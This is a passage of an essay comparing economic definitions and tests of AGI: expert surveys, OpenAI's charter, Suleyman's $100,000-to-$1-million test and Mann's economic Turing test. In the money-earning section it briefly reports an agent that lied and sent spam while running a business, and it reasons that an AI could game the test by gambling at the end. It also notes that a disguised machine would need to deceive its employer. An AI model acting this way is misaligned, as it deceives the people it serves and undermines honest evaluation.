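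Other failures come from repetition or change. For more than thirty years, Brooks's cash machine has asked him whether he wants to use Spanish, and he has never chosen it. A robot that repeated itself like this every day would be hard to live with. Rodney's grandchild may grow from a baby into a doctor while the robot is there, and a way of talking that suited the child will annoy the adult. A hospital might discover a fault in its new ward only on the first day that snow delays half the patients.

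During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis met thousands of dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm this. The system had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many cars needed help at once that the requests piled up, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. A test drive with a single car would not have revealed the problem.

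The power cut also showed how much the cars relied on people. Waymo has staff who advise the cars remotely, and it pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks made a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he repeated a remark that a cup of coffee had supported Lee while 200 engineers had supported AlphaGo. Short demonstrations can hide this help, but somebody has to pay for it over ten years.

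### One role or many jobs

Brooks gave no pass mark for either role. He thought people would have to keep challenging and evaluating the machines "over many years". He opposed turning the roles into competitions because he expected teams to game the rules, and preferred to let the market choose the best machines. But sales may not reflect how well a machine does the job, a problem Nilsson avoided by testing capability instead of deployment. Brooks expects a severe shortage of care workers, so families might buy a poor robot because the alternative is no help.

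Long trials can also produce outdated results, because developers now replace their leading models within months. By the end of a ten-year trial, the robot tested would no longer be on sale. If its makers kept updating it during the trial, the final version might have little in common with the first. Nilsson's fraction of jobs is quicker to measure, at least for work that testers can judge promptly, but it can miss failures that develop slowly.

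Passing in one role is good evidence that a system could do other jobs that need the same abilities. A robot that had looked after Rodney well for ten years could probably learn to be a hotel cleaner, and perhaps a security guard, but its success would be little evidence of whether it could check a company's accounts. A successful planner might well be good at organising meetings, but nobody would know whether it could control a robot washing dishes.

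We usually infer much more than this about people. An employer who hires a physics graduate as a trainee accountant assumes that someone who could learn physics can learn accounting, and experience with other graduates supports the assumption. Nobody has comparable experience with machines. Adams and colleagues quote John Laird and Robert Wray's warning that a design meeting some of the requirements for general intelligence can't necessarily be extended to meet the rest without losing the ones it already meets. A company could therefore spend years perfecting a care robot that can do nothing else.

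Testers could check this by giving the robot a second job once it had done the first well. If it learned the new work from instruction and practice, in about the time a person would need and without its makers reprogramming it, that would be much better evidence of general ability than another ten years with Rodney.

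## Economic definitions in expert surveys and the OpenAI charter

Rodney Brooks could describe his care worker and his logistics planner at length because he was setting goals for researchers. A survey definition has to be much shorter, since respondents must read it in a few seconds and then estimate when AI will meet it. Between 2012 and 2018, a grant-maker, a company and the designers of two surveys each condensed the idea of judging AI by its work into a sentence or two. Forecasts of AGI still depend heavily on wording of this kind.

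### Four wordings

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2016 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can take on "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050.

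Their definition is close to Nilsson's idea of automating most paid work. By "typical human" they presumably meant a typical member of the profession, since most people can't take out an appendix or audit a bank. Their respondents were also an unusual group, as Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Of the 170, 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Walsh suspected that other researchers would be more cautious. In his own survey, the median date for an even chance of AI at this level was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

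In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues adapted Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it much more demanding. In their 2016 survey, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's version used "most" rather than "every" and "at least as well" rather than "better", and did not require machines to be cheaper. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", which exists when "machines could be built" to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people can.

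In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, trying to decide what his organisation should prepare for, defined "transformative AI" as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition depends on the AI's effects and doesn't require particular abilities. A set of narrow programs could be transformative without being human-level if it sped up science enough, and a human-level machine might change little if governments banned its use.

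Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks "that humans are currently paid to do" machines could feasibly automate. The median answers were 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. The respondents gave an even chance of reaching 90 per cent within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50. They expected the step from 90 to 99 per cent to take as long as the rise from the current level to 90 per cent. A definition that requires "every" task should therefore produce a much later date than one that requires "most".

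The best-known wording of the four is in OpenAI's charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web reported the definition on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*.

| Source | Which work | Standard | Must it be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No |
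| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes |
| Karnofsky | Not specified | A change as big as the industrial revolution | No |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Outperform" humans | Not stated |

### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The survey took about 12 minutes. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong opinions about AI's future wouldn't be more likely to answer. Grace's team compared respondents with a sample of those who hadn't replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country.

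Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and had to say, for example, in how many years there would be a 50 per cent chance of HLMI. The other half saw fixed dates and had to give the probability. The two questions are logically equivalent but produced very different answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page by the research group that ran the survey, reports that the median answer for when there would be a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 40 years, while the median probability given for HLMI within 40 years was 30 per cent.

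Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. That year was 2061 for HLMI, 45 years after the survey, and 2138 for the full automation of labour, 122 years after it. The respondents also gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance within nine years and full automation a 10 per cent chance within 20. They disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74.

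### Why tasks and occupations gave different dates

The 77-year gap is strange because the two definitions describe almost the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts noted that HLMI therefore cannot come before the full automation of labour, but the respondents put it decades earlier. Read strictly, the wording makes this odder, because full automation only requires that machines "could be built", while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work.

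The method of combining the answers explains part of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the median was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation, a difference of 50 years. Pooling the two question formats and averaging the curves widened the difference to 77 years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and an instruction to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasts, therefore misdescribes the question when it explains that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

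Respondents may still have been thinking about adoption, since automating an occupation brings to mind redundancies, trade unions and licensing laws. But this doesn't fit one of the 2016 results. Respondents expected an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher in 50 years, ten years after others expected HLMI, even though few customers insist on a human AI researcher and no law requires one.

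A better explanation is that the question about occupations made people think about particular hard cases. Before they came to full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to go and date that too. The median was 100 years for this last occupation and 90 for all occupations. The figure for all occupations can't sensibly be lower, because it includes the occupation they had just named. Many people seem to have more or less repeated their answer about the hardest job they could think of.

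Respondents to the HLMI question did no such exercise. They read the words "every task" and probably pictured a very capable machine without going through the tasks it would have to master. If so, the later date comes from people who had thought harder about what "every" involves. Their forecast isn't necessarily better, because the exercise may have fixed their attention on one unusual job, but the extra thought is a reason not to treat the earlier date as the survey's real answer.

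Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They mention the sequence of occupations and the fact that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or an economic collapse could have given later dates for full automation. This effect was probably small, though, because respondents would have had to think such a disaster very likely for it to move the median by 50 years.

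### The later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 per cent.

| Round | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

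The 2138 date comes from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors*, while the journal version gives 2136. In 2023, only 774 people answered the question about occupations, compared with 1,714 for the one about tasks, so the dates for occupations are less certain.

Forecasts changed most between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, when the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues gave similar answers, so the change in opinion was real. Question wording still mattered as much as before. In 2023, respondents given fixed dates put HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

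Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 per cent. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. The survey's authors again found the gap hard to explain, though they thought the different definitions and questions might be partly responsible.

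These answers were almost two years old when published and predated the first results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The paper also says the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used for sampling. Both points suggest that a survey today would give earlier dates. How much earlier is hard to guess, because those companies' employees may be more optimistic for reasons other than knowing more.

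AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate. It reports that people had quoted the task date far more widely than the occupation date. By the survey's definitions, if HLMI arrives by 2042, every occupation will be automated by then too, but the survey's other respondents put that at 2098.

### The charter, one word at a time

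OpenAI defined AGI in passing while stating its mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It added that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. Judging whether OpenAI has fulfilled its mission therefore requires first deciding what the definition covers.

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that only make a person faster. If a translator uses a program to produce four times as many pages but still has to correct each one, the program doesn't qualify, however much money it makes. Systems that work alone for a day and then need someone to approve the result are harder to classify. Most employees work like this too, so needing some supervision can't disqualify a machine, but OpenAI didn't say how much would. The surveys' word, "unaided", is stricter. OpenAI also wrote "systems" in the plural, which might allow a large collection of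 special-purpose programs to qualify, the approach Nilsson wanted to avoid.

"Outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably" or Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well", but it leaves unclear whether price counts. Suppose a machine does a firm's accounts exactly as well as its accountant for a hundredth of her salary. The firm would probably replace her, but it isn't clear that the machine has outperformed her. "Humans" is also vague, because a program can beat the average adult at tax law much more easily than it can beat a tax lawyer. Even a very high score on OpenAI's own GDPval benchmark wouldn't quite show that a model outperforms professionals, because the main score counts ties as well as wins.

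"Most" means that a system can qualify with almost half the work still beyond it. As with Nilsson's fraction of jobs, the result depends on whether one counts occupations, workers or pay. "Economically valuable" suggests counting pay, but pay changes when machines start doing the work. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's pay goes to computer work and 40 per cent to manual work, and machines learn to do all of the computer work, which is most of the economically valuable work. Competition then cuts the price of computer work to a tenth, and people buy the same amount of it as before. For every 40 dollars spent on manual work, spending on computer work falls from 60 dollars to 6, so the machines' share by value falls to 13 per cent. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to measure value at the prices of a fixed year before the machines took over.

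The phrase "economically valuable" also leaves unclear whether unpaid work counts. A woman who gets her father out of bed every morning does the same work as a paid home health aide, but only the aide's work counts if the phrase means paid work. If it covers whatever people would otherwise have to pay for, it also includes the daughter's work and most of the world's cooking, cleaning and childcare.

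Whether the OpenAI charter's definition counts unpaid work affects whether an AI without a body could meet it. The definition includes paid physical work, such as roofing. But if only paid work counts and office work makes up more than half of all pay, a system could meet the definition without being able to do any physical work. Counting unpaid housework would make this much less likely. The definition is therefore easier to meet than it may appear, mainly because it requires only "most" work, so a system could meet it while being unable to do whole kinds of work.

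OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether a system met the charter's definition, and it has also defined AGI differently. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A set of simple, reliable programs might satisfy the charter without being smarter than anyone. A brilliant AI adviser might be smarter than humans but fail the charter's requirement of high autonomy if it had to leave every decision to a client.

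OpenAI also seems less attached to the term AGI than it was. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the principles published that year by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, give AGI less weight than the charter did. In *Our principles*, OpenAI writes that it expects to update its positions as it learns more. But its president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. Outsiders can't check such a hint against the charter without an agreed list of work, a reference year for prices and a judge.

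### "Levels of AGI" and newer definitions

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed existing definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They liked the charter's focus on what a system can do instead of how it works, and thought economic value could serve as a yardstick. But they objected that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price, although they may contribute indirectly to a film or a career in management. They also objected that a definition based on economic value seems to require people to deploy the system, when legal, ethical or social obstacles might keep a capable machine out of use.

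The first criticism is a good one, and unpaid care is another example. The second criticism is less fair to the charter, because a machine can outperform a proofreader in a trial without anyone buying it, just as Nilsson's machine could pass his test without taking a job. It applies much better to a definition based on earnings, such as the threshold of $100 billion in profits that reporters found in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

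Morris and colleagues proposed a grid to replace the single threshold. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other has six levels of performance, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 5 is superhuman, meaning better than all people. In between, a "competent" system is at least as good as half of skilled adults, an "expert" system beats 90 per cent of them and a "virtuoso" system beats 99 per cent. AlphaGo is a narrow virtuoso system. To count as general, a system must manage a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

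The grid compares machines with people who have the relevant skill and explicitly excludes physical work, settling two points that the charter left open. It also makes learning part of the definition, as Nilsson had wanted. But "a wide range" is no more exact than "most", and the levels are hard to apply until someone decides which tasks to test. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill this gap by proposing a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The proposal is to test abilities instead of jobs, which is roughly what the OECD tried in its second round of ratings. However, a score for reasoning or memory doesn't show what work a machine can do.

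Economists have also moved away from defining AGI by economic value. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, writing about how AI might transform the economy, define it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Their definition keeps the word "all" from the surveys but leaves out physical work and price. Economists have a practical reason to avoid defining AGI by its effect on the economy, because if they did, they couldn't ask what that effect would be.

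The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also defines AGI by occupations when it surveys its panel of experts. An AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. This is close to the AI Impacts date for every task and nearly half a century before its date for every occupation, although the panel was also asked about occupations. Leaving out manual work may explain some of the difference, but the panels and questions differ too much to say how much.

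Under a looser definition, some researchers say that AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that it already exists, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the respondents may not be typical. A researcher could also agree that today's models meet the Cybernews definition and still expect to wait decades for a machine that can do every job.

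## The money-earning test beside the older tests

The definitions in the expert surveys and OpenAI's charter describe what a machine must be able to do, but not how to test it. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running Inflection AI, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million, a test that anyone with enough money could run.

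### Suleyman's proposal

Suleyman set out his "modern Turing test" in an article for *MIT Technology Review* and in *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes the article's instruction, "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", with only $100,000 to invest. In the book, the platform is Amazon.

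The AI has to run a small consumer business from start to finish. *Touring the Turing Test again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Bloomberg's account of the steps. The AI researches an opportunity, draws up blueprints for a product, finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, writes a listing and sells the product on Amazon or Walmart's website. Suleyman's article also mentions negotiating contracts, dealing with logistics firms and running marketing campaigns.

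Suleyman allowed some human help, but much less than AI needed at the time. Analytics India Magazine quotes him saying a person would still have to "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line". In March 2023 a writer called Jackson Fall had given GPT-4 a budget of $100 and asked it to act as an entrepreneur. GPT-4's plan required him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website that linked to sellers of eco-friendly products. Suleyman thought an AI would have to do far more than outline a strategy and write some advertising copy.

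He wanted a new test because he doubted that passing Turing's was a meaningful milestone. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), he thought it showed nothing about what a system could do or understand, or whether it could plan ahead. Running a shop successfully requires planning, because an AI that spends its whole budget on advertising before the goods arrive can't pay the shipping bill.

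In the article, Suleyman also asked a different question from Turing's. He wanted to know whether a machine could make "a meaningful impact in the world", rather than whether it was "intelligent as such". He called a machine that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI). In *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman placed ACI between the AI people already had on their phones and a still speculative AGI. An ACI would achieve a wide range of goals that people set for it, with little supervision. Their examples include organising a retirement party, running a business strategy and planning an invasion. They meant the test as a warning that this stage had arrived, so Suleyman wasn't claiming that a machine that passed would be human-level.

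Mustafa Suleyman has changed his forecast for when an AI will pass the money-earning test several times. In June 2023 he expected a pass within two years, though a reader of Language Log suspected that year that it would always be two years away. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two forecasts from his book, about a year for a pass with "a few minor human interventions" and three to five years for a fully autonomous one. By December 2025 he expected a pass within two years, according to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview. Two months later he expected it before the end of 2026, according to *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a summary of an interview with the Financial Times. These two summaries are second-hand, but both describe the pass as still to come, more than a year after the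 book's earlier date.

### How the tests compare

The table compares Suleyman's test with the three older kinds. The single-role tests are Goertzel's robot student and Brooks's care worker and logistics planner.

| | Employment test | Coffee test | Single-role tests | Money-earning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of human jobs a machine can do acceptably | One chore in an unfamiliar home | Performance in one role over years | Profit from one business over a few months |
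| Who judges | Employers and customers, or examiners | In effect, the householder | Teachers, or the people the machine serves | Buyers, through what they spend |
| Starting resources | Training for each job | Whatever is in the kitchen | Courses, a home to work in or a client's documents | $100,000 |
| Human help | Teaching | Answers to questions, but no physical help | Teaching and conversation, with no stated limit | Approvals, a bank account and signatures |
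| Does it need a body? | For 13 of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs | Yes | The student and care worker do, the planner doesn't | No |
| What a failure shows | Which jobs are still out of reach | That at least one needed ability is missing or unreliable | A weakness in that role, perhaps one that took years to appear | Little, because a good business can also fail |

The AI in Suleyman's test doesn't need a body because it can pay people to make, pack and deliver the product. A robot that got this kind of help in the coffee test would fail, but in the money-earning test, finding and paying the right people is part of the skill. The test therefore measures how well an AI can organise other people's work. Only a few jobs on Nilsson's list test this ability, such as lodging manager and meeting planner.

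Letting the AI hire people also creates a loophole. Under Suleyman's description, the AI could hire an experienced shop manager, give her the rest of the budget and wait. This might be a shrewd decision, and company owners often make it, but the profit would then depend mostly on the manager's ability. The AI would have shown only that it can pick a good manager.

The person who approves the AI's decisions could have a similar effect. If the AI proposes ten products, she rejects the nine she thinks are silly, and the tenth makes a million dollars, she deserves some of the credit. A reader of Hackaday (2023), a website for electronics enthusiasts, expected most people to cheat by testing whether a human can make the money by following an AI's instructions. A careful tester would let the approver refuse only what is illegal or dangerous, and would publish a list of everything she refused.

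### Good work and profit

An employment test depends on whether an employer would accept the AI's work, while a money-earning test depends on the AI's profit. Good work can raise profit, but so can weak competitors, a cold winter or a change in fashion. The Remote Labor Index also reports its results in dollars, but those are the prices clients paid freelancers for the projects, so an AI gets credit if its work is good enough, regardless of market conditions.

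Suppose an AI designs a sturdy bicycle lamp, finds a reliable factory and orders 8,000 lamps at $10 each, planning to sell them for $25. While the lamps are being shipped, a larger company that is leaving the business starts selling a similar one for $9. The AI has to match that price and loses money. It has failed Suleyman's test, though an employer who looked at the design, the contract and the customer service might gladly keep it on as a product manager.

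An AI could also fail the test despite giving advice that many investors would value. It might study the market for two weeks, conclude that no product offers a decent chance of a tenfold return, and give back the $100,000 without having earned anything.

Profit can also come from very little ability. Another commenter on Language Log pointed out that almost every novelty gift and fashion item fails, but one that catches a trend can make a great deal of money. An AI could pick a hat at random, order as many as it can afford, and get rich because a singer wears a similar one on television the following week, but that would not be a good reason to employ it as a buyer.

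Hackaday suggested an even simpler way to make the money, using a spreadsheet to pick investment funds and leaving the money to grow. At 7 per cent a year, turning $100,000 into $1 million takes about 34 years, so Suleyman's time limit rules this out. Nina Schick, an AI commentator who recommended the same test in a 2024 speech reported by Analytics India Magazine, allowed six months, which requires growth of about 47 per cent a month. The time limit prevents an AI from passing by waiting, but it makes luck more important, since few safe investments grow that fast.

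The target has a similar effect near the end of the test. An AI that has built a sound business worth $500,000 with a week to go will fail if it carries on as before, but has a 50 per cent chance of passing if it stakes everything on a fair coin toss. The coin toss is therefore its best move in the test, although an employer would dismiss a manager who did this.

The instruction to "make $1 million" could mean sales instead of profit, and $1 million in sales is easy to reach. The AI could buy $100,000 worth of phone chargers, sell them for what it paid, and do the same nine more times. It would then have $1 million in sales but, after platform fees, less money than it started with. Most accounts describe the test as turning $100,000 into $1 million, which avoids this problem.

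An AI can also make money in ways that no employer should accept, such as selling counterfeits or posting fake reviews, and the final balance doesn't show whether it did. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent had 24 hours and $350 to grow a phone-app business. The agent lied, sent spam and brought in no new revenue.

Success in the money-earning test can also make it harder for others to pass. If one AI learns to do a receptionist's job, a second copy can do it just as well, and both pass the employment test. But if a thousand copies of the same AI all notice a gap in the market for bicycle lamps, they will bid up the factory's price and undercut one another, and most will fail because people want only so many lamps. The same system could therefore pass at one time and fail months later with the same abilities. One of the commenters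 also thought that anyone who had built an AI that could pass would be stupid to release it, in which case the public might not hear about a pass until long afterward.

### What one pass proves

Suppose an AI starts with $100,000, can't lose more than that, and has no edge, meaning that its bets break even on average. Its chance of reaching $1 million is then at most 10 per cent, because a higher chance would make it finish with more than $100,000 on average. A 20 per cent chance, for example, would give it an average of at least $200,000, even if it lost everything the rest of the time. The AI has the full 10 per cent chance only if every attempt ends with either exactly $1 million or nothing.

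Fees and other costs lower the real chance. Debt can raise it if the AI doesn't have to repay what it loses. Suppose a supplier lets the AI have another $100,000 of goods on credit and can't recover the money if the business collapses. The AI now has $200,000 to gamble with and needs $1.1 million to repay the supplier and keep $1 million, so its chance is up to 18 per cent.

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A company could run ten copies of its AI and announce only a success. It would need $1 million to start with, but on average one copy would gain $900,000 and the other nine would lose $100,000 each, so the company would break even.

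Even if every team makes only one attempt, most of the winners could have passed by luck. Suppose 100 AIs enter. Five are good at business and pass half the time. The other 95 have no edge and gamble with the best possible strategy, which lets them pass 10% of the time. On average, 2.5 of the good ones and 9.5 of the gamblers pass, so only about one winner in five is good at business. Half of the good ones fail, so a single failure is only weak evidence that an AI is bad at business.

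Repeating the test makes a lucky pass much less likely. An AI with no edge has at most one chance in a thousand of passing three times in a row, starting each time with a new $100,000. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Language Log, argued that a system that could "reliably" make the tenfold gain would soon have a lot of wealth and power. This is the best defence of the test, because the result would then matter whether or not the machine was intelligent in any wider sense. But it applies only to an AI that can repeat the gain, which a single pass doesn't show.

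Acceptance over a hundred jobs is much stronger evidence. Suppose testers draw 100 jobs at random from a list like Nilsson's, and employers accept the machine's work on 80 of them. If the machine could really do only half of the jobs on the full list, its chance of scoring 80 or more would be less than one in a billion. That chance would still be tiny if the testers ran ten copies and announced only the best result. They could estimate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the machine can do between 71 and 87 per cent of the jobs on the list, and they would know which 20 it failed.

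For this calculation, the jobs have to be separate. A hundred spreadsheets for the same accounting firm are closer to one job done a hundred times, and a single misunderstanding could spoil them all. If employers accepted all hundred, the testers would learn a lot about how well the machine makes spreadsheets but very little about what other work it can do.

Testers could also learn more from the money-earning test by checking the accounts as well as the final balance. An AI that made a modest profit on 30 of its 40 products has shown more ability than one that made the same total from a single product. But someone would have to judge which decisions were good, and Suleyman's test saves that work by leaving the judgement to the market.

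### Hiring a worker without knowing it is a machine

In 2025 Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" in an interview. An employer takes on an agent for a trial period without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. If the employer would hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed the test for that job. Of two summaries of the interview, *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* gives the length of the trial as one month and *Lenny’s Podcast* gives it as three.

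Mann set the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by money. Once machines could pass the test for that share, he would say that "transformative AI" had arrived, a term he preferred to AGI. *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars*, the interviewer's page on Lenny's Newsletter, nevertheless presents the test as a way of knowing when we have reached AGI, which it describes as likely by 2027 or 2028.

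Apart from the disguise, Mann's test is very close to Nilsson's employment test, since employers judge whole jobs and the score is a share of those jobs. A machine doesn't have to find a gap in the market or beat its rivals' prices. Mann also specified how to weight the jobs and how many are enough, which Nilsson had left open.

Mann's choice of weights can give odd results. In the earlier example with five occupations, a robot that could do only a home health aide's work would pass his threshold, while a machine that could do the other four jobs would not. That probably didn't trouble Mann, who seems to have been mainly interested in how much AI might change the economy.

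Disguising the machine goes back to Turing, and Nilsson did not use it. It prevents employers' attitudes to machines from affecting their judgment of the work. A hotel owner who distrusts machines might reject good work, and one who loves gadgets might accept bad work. Hiding the worker's identity removes both biases, as the unlabelled entries in GDPval were supposed to do.

But the disguise also excludes many jobs. An old man would notice that the aide lifting him out of bed was a robot, so a machine couldn't pass as a home health aide however well it did the work. If such jobs account for more than half of all pay, as they do in the example with five occupations, machines could never reach Mann's threshold. The test would work better if employers knew they might be hiring a robot and judged only the results, as they would in Nilsson's test.

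A machine might also have to work less well than it could to avoid detection. An assistant that answered every message within two seconds, even at four in the morning, would soon make its employer suspicious. It would have to slow down, take weekends off and perhaps claim to have a family, none of which bears on whether it can do the job. A real trial would also mean deceiving an employer for months and putting a person's name on the machine's contract. Testers could avoid most of these problems by telling employers beforehand that some of the workers on trial were machines.

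A few months is long enough to reveal many faults a one-day task would miss, such as forgetting what a client said three weeks ago. It is too short to reveal the rare accidents that Brooks's care worker might have in ten years. This is probably a reasonable compromise for most office jobs, since employers often give people a trial of about the same length.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a shorter version, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work that the candidate does through a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback while it takes calls. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

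Ng's version comes closer than Mann's to testing for the educable system that Nilsson wanted, because the machine has to learn the job during the test. The machine's developers can't prepare for the job in advance if the judge keeps it secret. However, Ng's pass mark is higher than Nilsson's "acceptably", and the test covers only work that people can do remotely. The judge would also need to repeat the test with perhaps 50 randomly chosen jobs to learn much about the machine's range.

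## Four older objections tested against current systems

In Ng's test, a judge could keep the job secret, which helps answer the objection that builders can get a machine through a test without making it more capable in general. That objection is much older than language models, as are three others to judging machines by their work: machines change a job instead of copying it, price and demand decide who gets the work, and people stop respecting a milestone once a machine has passed it. Critics had raised all four by 2019, mostly with chess programs and expert systems in mind.

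### A bundle of special-purpose programs could pass

In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes wrote that a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but would inevitably fail at others and so reveal that it wasn't acting from understanding. But a test can include only a limited number of tasks, and if it is a fixed list of jobs, builders only have to make a machine that can do those jobs, even if it would fail at others.

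Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement" approach, after the programming instruction that picks one of several pieces of code to run. A team writes a narrow program for each task, then adds a simple harness that chooses between them. Nilsson's employment test is the most vulnerable to this, because it counts jobs regardless of how the machine came to do them. OpenAI's charter is also vulnerable, because it uses the plural "systems". The money-earning test is safer, because nobody can list in advance all the problems a new business will have.

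The R1 program at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which the company called XCON, is an example of one piece of such a bundle. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind. Some left out essential parts, and others combined incompatible ones. Technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling the computer, but they couldn't keep up. Several attempts to write an ordinary program for the task had failed.

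John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter) built the replacement in 1979. It consisted of if-then rules, as he explains in *The Formative Years* (1981). Under one rule, if the program was fitting modules into a cabinet, the next module was of a certain type and there were enough free slots, the program checked whether there was also room on the panel. Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each step on average, but the rules were so specific that the program rarely had to undo a choice.

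The prototype had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Five months later it had about 750, because the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten were at a finer level of detail than the human editors normally worked out. By 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page. That page and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* both give the saving as $25 million a year, below the $40 million in some other accounts.

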